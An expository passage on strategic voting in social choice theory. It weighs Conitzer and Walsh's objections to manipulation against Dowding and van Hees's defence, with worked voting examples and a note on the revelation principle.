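Under a rule that protects the status quo, one voter's manipulation can make every other voter worse off. Suppose the status quo, x, wins unless another alternative has more first places than any rival, and four voters have the orders yzx, xyz, zxy and zyx. If all are truthful, z wins with two first places. The second voter, who likes z least, can rank y first instead. Then y and z tie, so x, her favourite, wins. The other three voters all lose because they prefer z to x.

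The theorem rebuts the charge of dishonesty, but it doesn't rule out harm to the other voters. The senator who named banishment manipulated sincerely, and doing so could leave 201 colleagues worse off.

Conitzer and Walsh object to the consequences of manipulation rather than to the voter's character. Dowding and van Hees had already answered several similar objections from Satterthwaite's 1973 thesis.

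**Unequal influence.** Well-informed voters can cast more effective ballots than others, which Conitzer and Walsh consider undesirable in many elections. Dowding and van Hees agree that informed voters gain an advantage, but they blame the unequal information. They argue that the chance to vote strategically gives people a reason to learn how the rule works and what their fellow citizens want, which a democracy should welcome. They also reject the complaint that Nader's supporters had an option that Gore's and Bush's supporters lacked, because each person had one vote and equality does not require people to cast it for their favourite. Their argument about learning is weaker where voters differ in the time or education they have for it, because the incentive may then widen the gap in information.

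Manipulation can waste effort even if everyone does it equally well, because voters spend time gathering information and working out ballots. Conitzer and Walsh compare this to a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone would be better off if nobody manipulated, but each voter does better by manipulating. Dowding and van Hees answer that finding out what others think, bargaining and forming coalitions are a valuable part of politics. Their argument is more convincing for members of a parliament than for a voter who only needs to know that d leads c by two Borda points.

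Conitzer and Walsh point out that if a third candidate's supporters vote for someone else, nobody learns how popular she was, which makes it harder to find better candidates for the next election. Satterthwaite had worried that strategic votes would obscure what representatives really believe and that voters would hide their preferences. Dowding and van Hees give two replies, though neither solves the problem Conitzer and Walsh describe. The first is that constituents mainly need to know how their representatives vote. The second is that people can gain by hiding their preferences even with two candidates, when no voter can manipulate majority rule. For example, supporters of the trailing candidate might pretend to back the leader so that the leader's real supporters think the race is won and stay at home.

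**Bad equilibria.** A popular candidate can lose because voters expect that candidate to lose. Suppose nine voters use plurality: three rank the candidates cab, two cba, two acb and two bca. A majority ranks c first and nobody ranks c last. But if everyone believes that c has no chance, they vote for whichever of a and b they prefer, and a wins by five votes to four. No single voter can get a better result by changing their ballot, although seven of the nine prefer c to a. The five who rank c first could elect c together, so the limits that Demeze and colleagues found do not apply here.

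Dowding and van Hees would presumably say that such voters have good reason to find out what the others think. Conitzer and Walsh argue that finding out may not be enough. Everyone may know that c is popular and still vote for someone else, because nobody knows that the others know it too.

**Unpredictable results.** Satterthwaite also objected that the winner comes to depend on voters' unreliable guesses about one another. Dowding and van Hees consider this perhaps the strongest of the five objections. They again answer that uncertainty encourages people to learn more, but they concede that manipulation may cause great inequality, inefficiency or randomness in some cases. They defend the possibility of manipulation while accepting that particular instances can be harmful.

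A defender of strategic voting might cite Lehtinen's simulations, in which it sometimes leads to better results. The *revelation principle*, which Conitzer and Walsh mention, weakens this argument. Roughly, if a voting procedure has a good equilibrium in which people vote strategically, another procedure produces the same outcomes without giving them a reason to misreport. Voters report their true preferences, and the procedure casts the strategic votes for them. Honesty is then best on average, given what each voter believes about the others, which is a weaker guarantee than strategy-proofness. The principle also assumes that voters can compute their best strategies. When they cannot, some procedures that give voters a reason to misreport do better than any truthful one.
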